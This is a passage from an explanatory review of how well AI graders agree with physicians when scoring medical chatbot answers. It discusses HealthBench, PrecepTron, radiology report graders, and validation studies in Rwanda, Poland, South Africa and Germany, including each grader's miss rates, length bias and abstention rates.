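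On these figures, GPT-4.1 predicts a physician's verdict slightly better than another physician does. It must also have contradicted some pairs of physicians who agreed, and those errors can't be attributed to disagreement between physicians.

The calculation also shows that a grader can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other, although Buckley and colleagues describe agreement between physicians as an upper bound. This can happen when the grader makes fewer random errors than individual physicians do. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a comparison by Bedi and colleagues in which a jury of models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. They attribute the difference to the jury's consistency rather than better judgement.

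### Later tests

Other researchers have reproduced the original result. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 on a random sample of 3,000 HealthBench cases. The researchers then used the grader on 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. Of the 41,180 criteria they applied, 85% were specific to one conversation, a kind that OpenAI's test had not covered.

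The two kinds of criteria sometimes gave conflicting results. Of the overviews that GPT-4.1 passed on the general criterion of containing no incorrect information, it also marked 28% as making a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had warned against. One of the two verdicts must be wrong unless the claim was harmful but not false.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the benchmark, compares graders with the majority of physicians instead of with each physician. Most disputed cases are one-to-one ties, so the scoring depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. The developers tried three graders, found no statistically significant difference between them, and kept the older GPT-4o-mini. With this grader, OpenAI's o1 model had an error rate of 20% on the consensus criteria, compared with 8% in OpenAI's paper. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard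 error was about two percentage points even with only 250 conversations. The change of grader may explain it, but the scoring code also differs.

OpenAI uses a new grader, GPT-5.4, for HealthBench Professional, a benchmark released in April 2026 with 525 tasks from conversations between clinicians and ChatGPT. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the benchmark, describes the new grader as more capable than the previous one but gives no figure for GPT-5.4's agreement with physicians.

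The choice of grader affects the results on this benchmark. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested a medical AI system built by their company, TietAI. It scored 62.7% with GPT-5.4 as grader and 65.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This 3.2-point difference is nearly as large as the 3.7-point lead they report over OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians.

Two newer benchmarks use a different design. *ClinConsensus* (2026) pairs a GPT-5.1 grader with a small model trained under physicians' supervision. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians in China checked one AI system's answers to 159 items, and their majority verdict on each criterion served as the reference. The researchers accepted their grader if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the three reviewers' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the reviewers'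 average.

The second condition is easier to meet with a smaller test, because a smaller test produces a wider confidence interval, which is more likely to include the physicians' average. A weak grader could therefore pass because the researchers tested it on too few answers. A safer rule would require the whole interval to lie above a minimum set in advance.

### Where the physicians' disagreement comes from

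Borgohain and Mariathas used a linear mixed model to find out why the HealthBench verdicts vary. The model treats each verdict, coded as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", as a sum:

verdict = overall average + effect of the criterion + effect of the physician + remainder

The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance, since answers meet some criteria more often than others. The physician accounted for only 2.4%, so few physicians were much more lenient or severe than their colleagues. Neither the criterion nor the physician explained the remaining 81.8%.

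This remainder includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case itself. They treat all of it as disagreement over individual cases. The share of cases on which physicians split allows a rough correction. If two physicians differ on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of 0.225, or about 0.113, out of a total of 0.181. After subtracting the variance due to differences in physicians' general leniency, disagreement over particular cases is still the largest part, at about 60% of the total variance, while real differences between answers account for about 22%.

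Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to explain why physicians split on some cases and not others. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of this variation. No pair of medical specialties differed significantly. A model using features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. A model using numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

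Missing context and ambiguous wording had a clearer effect on disagreement. The physician graders split on 28.0% of the conversations that separate groups of physicians had labelled as having either problem, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. For example, a question about a child's fever that omits the child's age may divide physicians more than a question on which the research is inconclusive. Better-specified test questions could therefore reduce disagreement, but the labels explained only about 3% of it.

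These results are discouraging for anyone who wants a grader to clear routine answers and refer contested ones to a clinician, because neither the text nor the topic usefully predicted which answers physicians would dispute. Disagreement was also above average, at 25.8%, for emergency referrals, where a wrong verdict can do the most harm.

No physician graded the same case twice, so a disagreement could mean that two physicians hold different views or that one of them would have given a different verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians are similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement is random, but only having them grade the same cases again could show whether they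 are.

### Can a grader with equal agreement replace a physician?

Equal agreement does not mean that a grader makes the same mistakes as a physician. Suppose that a panel reads 100 answers and rejects 10 of them. Six omit a date for a routine follow-up visit, and four tell patients with emergency symptoms to wait until morning. Two graders are then compared with the panel:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
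|---|---|---|
| Missing follow-up dates passed (of 6) | 4 | 0 |
| Emergencies passed (of 4) | 0 | 4 |
| Acceptable answers rejected (of 90) | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement with the panel | 93% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The graders even have the same number of false passes, so counting right and wrong verdicts can't distinguish them. Yet Grader A's mistakes would cause some patients to miss an appointment, while Grader B's could cause deaths. A physician who also agreed with the panel on 93% of answers would probably be more like Grader A, because medical training strongly emphasises recognising emergencies, but the agreement figure doesn't show which kind of mistakes a grader makes.

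HealthBench weights each criterion from −10 to +10 points when it scores an AI system. The test of its grader did not use these weights, so every "met" or "not met" judgment counted equally. Weighting errors by the harm they could cause would distinguish Grader A from Grader B, but physicians would then have to agree on the weights.

Replacing many physicians with one grader also means that a single blind spot affects more answers. One physician's blind spot affects only the answers that physician reads, and a colleague on the same panel may catch the error. The grader's blind spot affects every answer, and running it a second time offers little protection because the same model reading the same text will tend to make the same mistake.

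If a grader agrees with physicians about as much as they agree with one another, that is therefore reasonable evidence for adding it to a panel as one of several readers, but much weaker evidence for letting it work alone.

### Errors that a panel shares

A larger panel, like an ensemble of graders, reduces random errors but not the errors that all its members make. Suppose a panel scores 1,000 answers, of which 50 recommend an outdated antibiotic dose that every member still considers correct. On the other 950, each physician independently makes a random error 10% of the time. One physician would make about 95 random errors. A majority vote among three would leave about 27, and a vote among five about 8. All 50 answers with the outdated dose would pass regardless of the panel's size.

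Random errors in the physicians' scores have no consistent connection with the text of an answer, so they tend to cancel out over many training examples. A grader can then come closer to the panel's average view than any one member does. The outdated dose, however, appears in the text every time, so the grader learns to give full marks to answers containing it.

The random errors cancel better with more data. Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron on the score the physicians agreed on or, when there was none, on one physician's score picked at random. The landmark diagnostic cases had only 93 scored answers, so some of the random error may have remained in the grader.

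Testing a grader against the same panel whose scores it was trained on can't reveal errors that the panel's physicians share. If the panel accepts an outdated dose, a grader that marks it wrong will score lower. To find such errors, researchers need a reference that the panel did not produce, such as a current guideline, scores from physicians elsewhere, or patient outcomes.

*Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI's neglect of treatment outcomes, used a language model to compare the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. According to OpenMFM, at least three physicians had reviewed every example in that benchmark. The model flagged 28 criteria as contradicting the guidelines, or 2.8% of the 985 with clinical content. But the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3% in this check, so some or even all of the 28 could be false alarms. Physicians may also have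 good reasons to depart from a guideline. The 28 criteria are best treated as a list for specialists to review.

### A human panel or a fixed grader?

Rodman, Zwaan, Olson and Manrai titled their 2025 *NEJM AI* article *When it comes to benchmarks, humans are the only way*. Buckley and colleagues cite it when they grant that physician scoring has face validity, because such scoring measures AI systems against a real-world comparator. Physicians have other advantages, since they can reject an answer for a danger missing from the rubric and change their minds when a colleague points out a mistake. A trained grader also depends on physicians for whatever authority its scores have.

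Buckley and colleagues stress the weaknesses of human panels. Most are small, and many come from a single hospital or specialty. Results may depend on whether the researchers chose generalists or specialists, and whether they chose average physicians or leading experts. If each study uses a new panel, a difference in scores between two AI systems could come from a difference between the panels. A fixed grader scores each new system by the standard of the panel it was trained on. Researchers could also train one grader on generalists' scores and another on specialists', and see whether a study's conclusions change.

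Rodman, Zwaan and Manrai worked on both the 2025 article and PrecepTron, so the two sides are closer than the article's title suggests. Buckley and colleagues still consider physician evaluation essential for measuring how AI affects patient care and clinicians' decisions. They acknowledge that PrecepTron reproduces its panel's standard, including its biases, and does not test that standard. They leave open whether other panels would agree.

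The HealthBench data only partly support the argument for a fixed grader. Few of the HealthBench physicians were consistently lenient or severe, so two large panels from the same pool should give similar average scores. For comparing AI systems, the main advantage of a fixed grader over large panels would then be its lower cost. A fixed grader improves reproducibility more when the alternative is a small panel, where one severe physician can shift the average. But a grader trained on a small panel that includes such a physician repeats that severity in every later study.

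A fixed grader's consistency can be misleading when it judges single answers. Two HealthBench physicians would disagree on more than a fifth of cases, and anyone reading their verdicts would see which ones. A grader that gives the same verdict every time hides this disagreement without resolving it. Hospitals that use such a grader to clear answers should at least keep the individual physicians' scores from its training and validation, so that they can see which kinds of answer divided the panel.

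## Does a grader stay accurate on tasks, places and answers it was not trained on?

Buckley and colleagues kept PrecepTron's test cases separate from its training cases, but the two sets closely resembled each other. Both came from the same studies and used the same rubrics and physician panels. A hospital therefore can't tell from the agreement figures how PrecepTron would score discharge letters, or how well it would match the hospital's own physicians. Buckley and colleagues warn other teams that "validation on someone else's task does not transfer". For each new task, they suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers that range from poor to good, each scored by at least two physicians.

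### Answers to fragments of cases

Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to score an unusual kind of answer, in an experiment too large for physicians to grade by hand. They showed GPT-5 the opening words of a case and asked for an answer, then showed it a little more and asked again. The excerpts grew in steps of 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) up to 190 tokens, and then in steps of 100.

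One part of the experiment used 50 NEJM cases published since the start of 2025, too late for GPT-5 to have memorised them. A typical case presentation is about 1,080 words long. By PrecepTron's scores, GPT-5 needed at most 50 tokens (about 40 words) to include the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the cases, in a list of three for 14%, and to give it as a single diagnosis for 12%. On all four landmark diagnostic cases, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points within 50 tokens. It did the same on four of five management questions, and needed 10 tokens for three of them.

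Buckley and colleagues conclude that current tests may reward good guesses more than clinical reasoning. That conclusion depends on PrecepTron accurately grading answers that are largely guesswork, but they report no physician scores for these answers. They found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, but PrecepTron graded those answers too, so the second result doesn't show whether the grader is accurate.

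The list that missed the fistula but received full marks comes from this experiment. GPT-5 wrote it after receiving only 20 tokens. Buckley and colleagues suggest that leniency learned from the physicians could explain the score, but PrecepTron may also have given credit for shared words. The reference diagnosis was a fistula "after percutaneous catheter ablation for atrial fibrillation", and two of GPT-5's suggestions also mention atrial fibrillation. However, atrial fibrillation was the reason for the earlier procedure, not the diagnosis.

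If PrecepTron matched words, it could pass answers that the physicians whose scores it was trained on would reject, especially when a long reference diagnosis mentions a common condition. Asking the original panel to score this answer and others like it would help distinguish the two explanations.

One wrong score has little effect on the experiment's main result. If the fistula case were not counted as solved, the result would fall from seven of 50 cases (14%) to six (12%). But one of the seven cases PrecepTron counted as solved from a list of three would be a false pass.

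Another published example is also debatable. For a man with fever, cough and vision loss, GPT-5 suggested an eye infection that had spread from pneumonia, and named *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as one of two possible bacterial causes. The true diagnosis was a *Klebsiella* infection that had spread through the body. Buckley and colleagues count GPT-5's answer as the exact diagnosis, but a stricter physician might not.

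The landmark results are harder to interpret. In three of the four examples that Buckley and colleagues show, GPT-5's three suggestions did not include the true diagnosis. For a 63-year-old woman with worsening fatigue, GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency and depression, but she had pernicious anaemia (a failure to absorb vitamin B12). Buckley and colleagues point out that the landmark rubric gives credit for reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so a high score may be justified. But PrecepTron had matched physicians on only 61% of the ordinary landmark answers, so grader errors could also explain the high scores.

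### New tasks and rubrics

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) tested a trained grader on an outside dataset. The grader compares an AI-written radiology report with a reference report. To build it, they trained the open model Qwen3-30B on about 1,500 report paragraphs from RaTE-Eval, a dataset covering nine types of scan and 22 parts of the body. Experts had given each AI-written report an overall score from 0 to 5.

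The researchers measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which depends on how two sets of scores order every possible pair of reports:

tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

A tau of 1 means that the grader and the experts rank the reports in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The trained grader reached 0.578 on RaTE-Eval's test reports, compared with 0.463 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best single prompted model. If there were no ties, 0.578 would mean that the grader and the experts ordered about 79% of pairs the same way.

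On RadEval, a separate dataset of chest X-ray reports, the trained grader's tau was 0.185, meaning it ordered about 59% of pairs correctly, when guessing would get 50%. GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model given only a prompt, reached 0.371 on the same reports. A team that had seen only the RaTE-Eval results would have chosen the grader that did worse on RadEval.

The two datasets also differ in what the experts recorded. RadEval's experts counted the errors in each report and gave no overall score, so any grader that returns an overall score was likely to do somewhat worse on RadEval. But GPT-4.1 mini's tau fell only from 0.447 to 0.371 with the same change. Unfamiliar scans are also an unlikely cause, because RaTE-Eval includes X-rays. The trained grader may have learned scoring habits specific to RaTE-Eval's experts, which made it more accurate on the reports they scored but less accurate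 on others.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern outside medicine, where graders fine-tuned to assess chatbot answers generalised worse than GPT-4. The radiology result shows the same problem with newer models and medical text. But training can help a grader on more than one task, since MedVAL's training improved average performance on a test in which half the tasks were new.

Developers designed most radiology graders for chest X-rays and validated many of them on a set of just 50 reports. Bologna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues in which graders trained on chest X-ray reports tended to do worse on RaTE-Eval, which covers a wider range of scans, though GREEN was an exception. Bologna and colleagues also found that GREEN's instructions, written for chest X-rays, worked fairly well on RaTE-Eval when given to general-purpose models.

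GREEN does much worse on a different benchmark. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used ReEvalMed, a set of 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. In half the pairs, the second report contains an error that could affect treatment. In the other half, the reports differ only in harmless ways, such as a synonym. A good grader should flag only the errors.

The table compares four graders across the three datasets. The ReEvalMed columns give the share of pairs each grader handled correctly. The last two columns give the Kendall's tau that Bologna and colleagues obtained when they ran each method with GPT-4.1 mini.

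| Grader | ReEvalMed: dangerous errors flagged | ReEvalMed: harmless differences ignored | RadEval: tau | RaTE-Eval: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% | 0.332 | 0.420 |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% | 0.295 | 0.312 |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% | 0.173 | 0.137 |

GREEN is the weakest of the four graders on ReEvalMed and the strongest on the other two datasets, while FineRadScore does well on ReEvalMed and comes last on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different underlying models and measured different things. For example, FineRadScore did better than GREEN on RadEval when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 mini. Still, a hospital's choice of grader would depend heavily on which benchmark it used.

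CRIMSON's result on ReEvalMed is encouraging for trained graders. According to Lu and colleagues, CRIMSON's developers trained it on 140,000 pairs of reports with severity labels from GPT-5, and a different team built ReEvalMed. Lu and colleagues compared 11 scoring methods, and CRIMSON had the best balance. But they used the ReEvalMed results to choose each method's cut-off between "dangerous" and "harmless". A hospital would have to set the cut-off beforehand and would probably get somewhat worse results.

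Lu and colleagues also trained their own graders on 4,000 pairs of reports into which Claude had inserted dangerous errors or harmless changes. Before training, the small model MedGemma-4B flagged 49% of the dangerous errors in ReEvalMed and ignored 9% of the harmless differences. After training, it flagged 75.5% and ignored 80%. The gain is large, but the training and test reports came from the same collection of chest X-rays. Claude had also used ReEvalMed's test examples to write the descriptions of errors that guided the training data, although the researchers told it not to reuse or paraphrase them. They tested generalisation on another collection, Open-i, and left other languages, types of scan and clinical settings to future work.

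Even within one dataset, a grader can grade one kind of report much better than another. When Bologna and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to grade RaTE-Eval, its tau was 0.559 for CT scans but 0.358 for CT scans of blood vessels. They advise against using such graders to certify report-writing systems for clinical use.

### Rwanda: questions from community health workers

The evidence from other countries mostly concerns prompted graders. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used questions that Rwandan community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. Five AI models and local clinicians answered the questions, and the researchers selected 524 answers for evaluation, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, the country's most widely spoken language.

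Six doctors from Butaro District Hospital scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm, understanding of local conditions and demographic bias. Two doctors scored each answer independently. If their scores on a criterion differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer with a supervising doctor. The researchers dropped 18 answers on which the doctors couldn't agree.

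Five prompted graders scored the same answers. Their prompt contained the rubric, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favour long answers. Williams and colleagues called a grader equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the doctors'. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single grader and was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. The best weighted combination of graders was equivalent on five. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient than the doctors on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was harsher on eight.

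Equivalence in this sense concerns average scores, so it is relevant to approving a system but is little evidence that a grader scores individual answers correctly. Suppose doctors give half the answers a 2 and the other half a 4, and a grader gives the first half a 4 and the second half a 2. The averages are identical, but the grader is wrong every time. When Williams and colleagues compared scores answer by answer, the average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a grader and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.53 between two graders. Agreement among the graders is therefore a poor sign that a doctor would agree with them.

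None of the graders detected demographic bias, meaning unfair treatment based on characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity or income. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the doctors found bias in some of the answers. Combining the graders therefore could not help. A health ministry that relied on these scores could approve a biased system and believe that it had checked for bias.

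The graders did not fail in the same way on understanding of local conditions, so general ignorance of Rwanda doesn't fully explain the result. Without comparison answers from a wealthier country, the study also can't show how much of the poor agreement is due to location. Williams and colleagues suggest the rubric matters too. They used broad criteria with five-point scales, while HealthBench's grader answers narrower yes-or-no questions. A prompt with Rwandan guidelines and more examples might also have improved the results.

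The study tested the effect of language more directly by comparing how far each grader's expected scores were from the doctors' in English and in Kinyarwanda. From English to Kinyarwanda, the distance grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, which became more lenient, by 0.12 for GPT-5, which became harsher, and by only 0.05 for Claude. GPT-OSS came 0.13 points closer to the doctors. An equally weighted average of all five graders hardly changed, probably because some became harsher and others more lenient.

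Changing the language had a modest effect on most graders' average scores. For certification, the most worrying change is that MedGemma became more lenient. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the English and Kinyarwanda samples contained different answers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the report on the original set of questions and answers, also notes that some of the clinicians' answers were machine translations.

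### Poland: open-ended exam questions

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader in Polish, a language that AI developers support less than English. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones and prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge whether each answer was correct, using the official answer as a reference. Medical experts also judged a sample of the answers.

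Agreement between the grader and the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.649. Agreement among the experts was 0.921, but the researchers calculated that figure from a small set of shared items and excluded one of the six experts as an outlier. The true gap is therefore probably smaller.

The experts accepted 220 of the 743 answers, and the grader accepted 270. With a kappa of 0.649, these totals imply that the grader rejected about 33 answers that the experts had accepted, and accepted about 83 of the 523 that the experts had rejected, or 16%. That 16% would be high for a grader that was certifying individual answers, although an incorrect exam answer isn't necessarily dangerous.

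A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some answers used non-existent medical terms, including mixtures of Polish with English or Latin. Others added unnecessary material that contained an error. Lasik and colleagues found that the grader relied more than the experts did on overlap with the official answer, while the experts noticed errors elsewhere in the text. An answer could therefore name the right drug, add a wrong dose and still pass. Not every disagreement concerned language, and the sample came only from Polish exams, so the study doesn't show whether the grader would have done better in English.

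### South Africa: a calibrated jury

The most favourable result from a new setting comes from South African public hospitals. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) tested a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Panels of two specialists had reviewed 300 real cases, agreed on their own diagnoses, and then scored 330 diagnoses from AI models and hospital doctors. The scores ran from 1 to 5 and covered the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and the patient's safety.

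The jury was stricter than the specialists but ordered the diagnoses in a similar way. The researchers therefore corrected its scores with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from the jury's scores to the panel's that can rise or stay flat but never fall. Suppose the panel's average score was 2.5 for diagnoses the jury scored 2, 3.8 for those it scored 3, and 3.6 for those it scored 4. The curve would turn a 2 into 2.5. Because it can't drop from 3.8 to 3.6, it would turn both 3 and 4 into 3.7 if those two groups were the same size.

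Rouillard and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of the three models and each of the four scores. To test the method, they repeatedly fitted the curves on four-fifths of the diagnoses and checked them on the rest. The correction brought the jury's average scores close to the panel's. The jury's ranking of the eight leading sources of diagnoses was also close to the panel's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 before the correction and 0.82 after.

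Other specialists re-scored 30 of the diagnoses, using the same information as the jury. On every measure, the corrected jury agreed with the original panels at least as closely as these specialists did. This supports using the jury to compare AI systems in these hospitals and shows that a prompted grader can do well outside the wealthy countries that supply most medical benchmarks.

The jury also seemed better at recognising dangerous diagnoses. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the panel gave a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for the specialists who re-scored them. But the specialists saw only two of the nine cases in which any evaluator made a severe error, so the 16.7% comes from at most two errors.

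The definition of a severe error is also narrow. If the panel gave a diagnosis 2 for safety and the jury gave it 4, the difference would be too small to count as severe, although a hospital might well treat a 4 as a pass. The 4.2% comes from the jury's original, stricter scores. Correcting for strictness raises most scores, so the jury could miss dangerous diagnoses more often.

Some errors resulted from missing information. In one case, the panel considered a diagnosis dangerous because doctors would treat a stroke differently in a younger patient, but the jury did not know the patient's age. In another case, the panel was wrong because it overlooked a tuberculosis diagnosis in the list.

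The jury's prompt included the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning, whereas the Rwandan graders had no such reference. This reference already contained much of the local knowledge the jury needed to judge how closely another diagnosis matched the specialists'. When a patient asks a chatbot a new question, no specialist has worked out the answer beforehand, so the South African results offer little support for clearing individual answers in that situation.

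Isotonic regression also depends on the setting in which researchers fit the curve. All the checks used cases from the same study, so they don't show whether the curve would suit another country's hospitals. A new hospital could fit its own curve, but it would need scores from its own specialists. The correction also can't reverse the order of two answers, so if a grader scores a dangerous answer above a safe one, the correction can at best make their scores equal.

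Buckley and colleagues suggest adapting PrecepTron in a different way, by retraining it on a small set of answers that local physicians have scored. Retraining can change how the grader ranks answers, so in principle it could fix errors that isotonic regression can't. The team did not test this with a panel from another country.

### New AI systems and their writing styles

Graders often score answers from AI systems that did not exist when the graders were validated. Lasik and colleagues had experts check the Polish grader on answers from four AI models, then used it to compare 21. They also used it on exams for pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians, although the experts had checked it only on answers to medical exams.

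Rouillard and colleagues had a broader basis for using their jury on new systems, because they fit the curves to diagnoses from 23 AI models of varying quality. They then applied the jury to 3,034 further diagnoses, most from ten newer models. The variety in the original sample makes it less likely that a new system's answers will be unlike anything in it. But a better system may make different mistakes. For example, a grader that caught an older system's frequent omission of a drug interaction may miss the error when a newer system mentions the interaction but recommends the wrong dose.

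Buckley and colleagues retrained the landmark adapter on only human answers. The result is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that a grader trained on physicians' writing may be able to grade an AI system's. But the test was small, and the AI answers removed from training came from GPT-4 and o1, which are both now old.

Evidence on whether graders favour related models is mixed. Rouillard and colleagues found that graders gave diagnoses from their own developer's models at most 0.041 extra points on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Buckley and colleagues also found no systematic preference among three commercial graders on four tasks. In Rwanda, though, the odds of a higher score were 1.66 times as great when Gemini graded answers from its own model family, and 1.23 times as great when GPT-5 did the same. The Rwandan doctors favoured answers written by clinicians more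 strongly, with an odds ratio of 2.65. It is unclear how much of that preference was bias and how much reflected better knowledge of local practice.

Answer length may matter more. Williams and colleagues estimated that when an answer was longer by one standard deviation (the typical variation in length), the odds of a higher score were multiplied by 1.20 for the doctors and for GPT-5, but by 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini, despite the instruction to ignore length. If a developer updates a chatbot so that it writes longer answers, its scores from Claude or Gemini could rise without a similar rise in the doctors' scores.

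Four of the five Rwandan graders were also too lenient about irrelevant material, but showed no such pattern for missing information. This leniency could matter to patients because long answers can hide an urgent instruction. It also makes Claude's relatively good agreement with the doctors weaker evidence, since that agreement may depend on the mix of short and long answers in the sample.

Before using a grader on a new AI system, a hospital could ask physicians to score some of that system's answers and compare their scores with the grader's. Buckley and colleagues suggest using 50 to 100 answers, which should be enough to reveal a large change in strictness but would show much less about how often the grader passes unsafe answers. If 5% of the system's answers are unsafe, a sample of 100 will contain about five of them, and a grader that misses 20% of unsafe answers has about a one-in-three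 chance of catching all five.

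## How many unsafe answers would a grader pass?

The number depends on how common unsafe answers are and what share of them the grader misses, and an agreement figure doesn't show either one. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the grader passed 865, and 10 of those (1.2%) were unsafe. It missed 20% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones. These error rates are realistic, since GPT-4o had almost the same ones in the MedVAL study after training on physicians' scores.

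Suppose the same grader moves to a service where 15% of answers are unsafe instead of 5%, perhaps because the patients are sicker or the chatbot is weaker. Out of 1,000 answers, it now passes 765 of the 850 safe ones and 30 of the 150 unsafe ones. The unsafe share of passed answers is 30/795, or 3.8%, more than three times as high as before. Agreement with physicians barely moves, from 89.5% to 88.5%. In general:

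unsafe share of passed answers = (u × m) / [u × m + (1 − u) × (1 − f)]

Here u is the share of all answers that are unsafe, m is the share of unsafe answers that the grader passes, and f is the share of safe answers that it flags as unsafe.

The formula also gives the highest miss rate a hospital could accept. If the hospital wants at most one in 1,000 passed answers to be unsafe, and 5% of all answers are unsafe, this grader could miss no more than 1.7% of the unsafe ones. If only 1% of the chatbot's answers were unsafe, the grader could miss up to 8.9% of them. Improving the chatbot can therefore do as much for safety as improving the grader.

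### Agreement on good and bad answers

Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, measured the two kinds of error separately. MAM-AI is an offline app that answers medical questions for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. To find a grader to evaluate it, Ren tested five candidates on 6,853 HealthBench items that physicians had already marked "met" or "not met".

The first three columns below show how often each grader agreed with the physicians on items where the physicians agreed with one another. The last column uses the formula above to calculate from these figures the share of each grader's "met" verdicts that contradict the physicians.

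| Grader | All items | Physicians: met | Physicians: not met | Wrong "met" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 9.1% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 7.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 4.3% |

The five models' ranking by overall agreement is the exact reverse of their ranking by how well they recognise unmet criteria. Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement but approves more than half of the criteria physicians marked "not met". A program that always answers "met" has higher overall agreement than three of the five models.

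Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, an open model that other researchers can use to reproduce the scores. It marked criteria as met about as often as physicians did (3.8 percentage points less). It is a reasonable choice for comparing versions of an app but would be a poor one for certification, because it approves nearly a third of the criteria that physicians considered unmet. GPT-5 approves only 18.1% of those, but it also rejects 29.9% of the criteria that physicians considered met, so clinicians would have to re-read many good answers.

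An answer can fail a criterion by being vague, so an unmet criterion doesn't always mean the answer is unsafe. The validation also used HealthBench's physicians, not clinicians in Zanzibar, and a planned field test did not go ahead. The table shows which graders approve too much, but not how often unsafe advice would reach a midwife.

### Graders that rarely decline to judge

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* examined whether automated graders abstain, as a physician can, when they lack the expertise to judge an answer. The researchers built MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German fill-in-the-blank questions from medical students' flashcards, and had five AI models answer each one. Ten physicians and nine prompted graders marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained. Most questions went to only two or three of the physicians.

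The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. Both figures come from the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.612, so comparing the grader with that figure would have made it look better than a physician.

Physicians and graders differed much more in how often they abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, gave a verdict on all 19,000 answers. Five others abstained on at most 0.51%. The remaining two, both small models, abstained on 4% to 6%, but they were the least accurate. One abstained more often on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

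Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' majority on about 12% of answers to the 200 shared questions, and none of those verdicts came with a warning. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on this grader's abstentions to decide which answers a clinician should read. Abstaining more often would help only if the grader did so mainly when its verdict would otherwise be wrong, which the study did not test. The low abstention rates don't prove overconfidence, because the instructions tied abstention to missing expertise, and a neurologist has a clearer reason than a general-purpose model to decline a question about childbirth.

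Using one model as both chatbot and grader is also a concern. In the study, four of five models accepted their own answers more often than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Part of this gap may be general leniency rather than a preference for their own answers, because the calculation doesn't correct for how leniently each model grades other models' answers. Either cause would produce extra false passes.

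Each answer in MedQADE is only a word or short phrase, and the researchers state that their results do not establish clinical safety. Agreement may be lower on real cases. *AI Consilium* cites a multicentre study by Shi and colleagues in which ratings by more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI graders.

### The same verdict for different reasons

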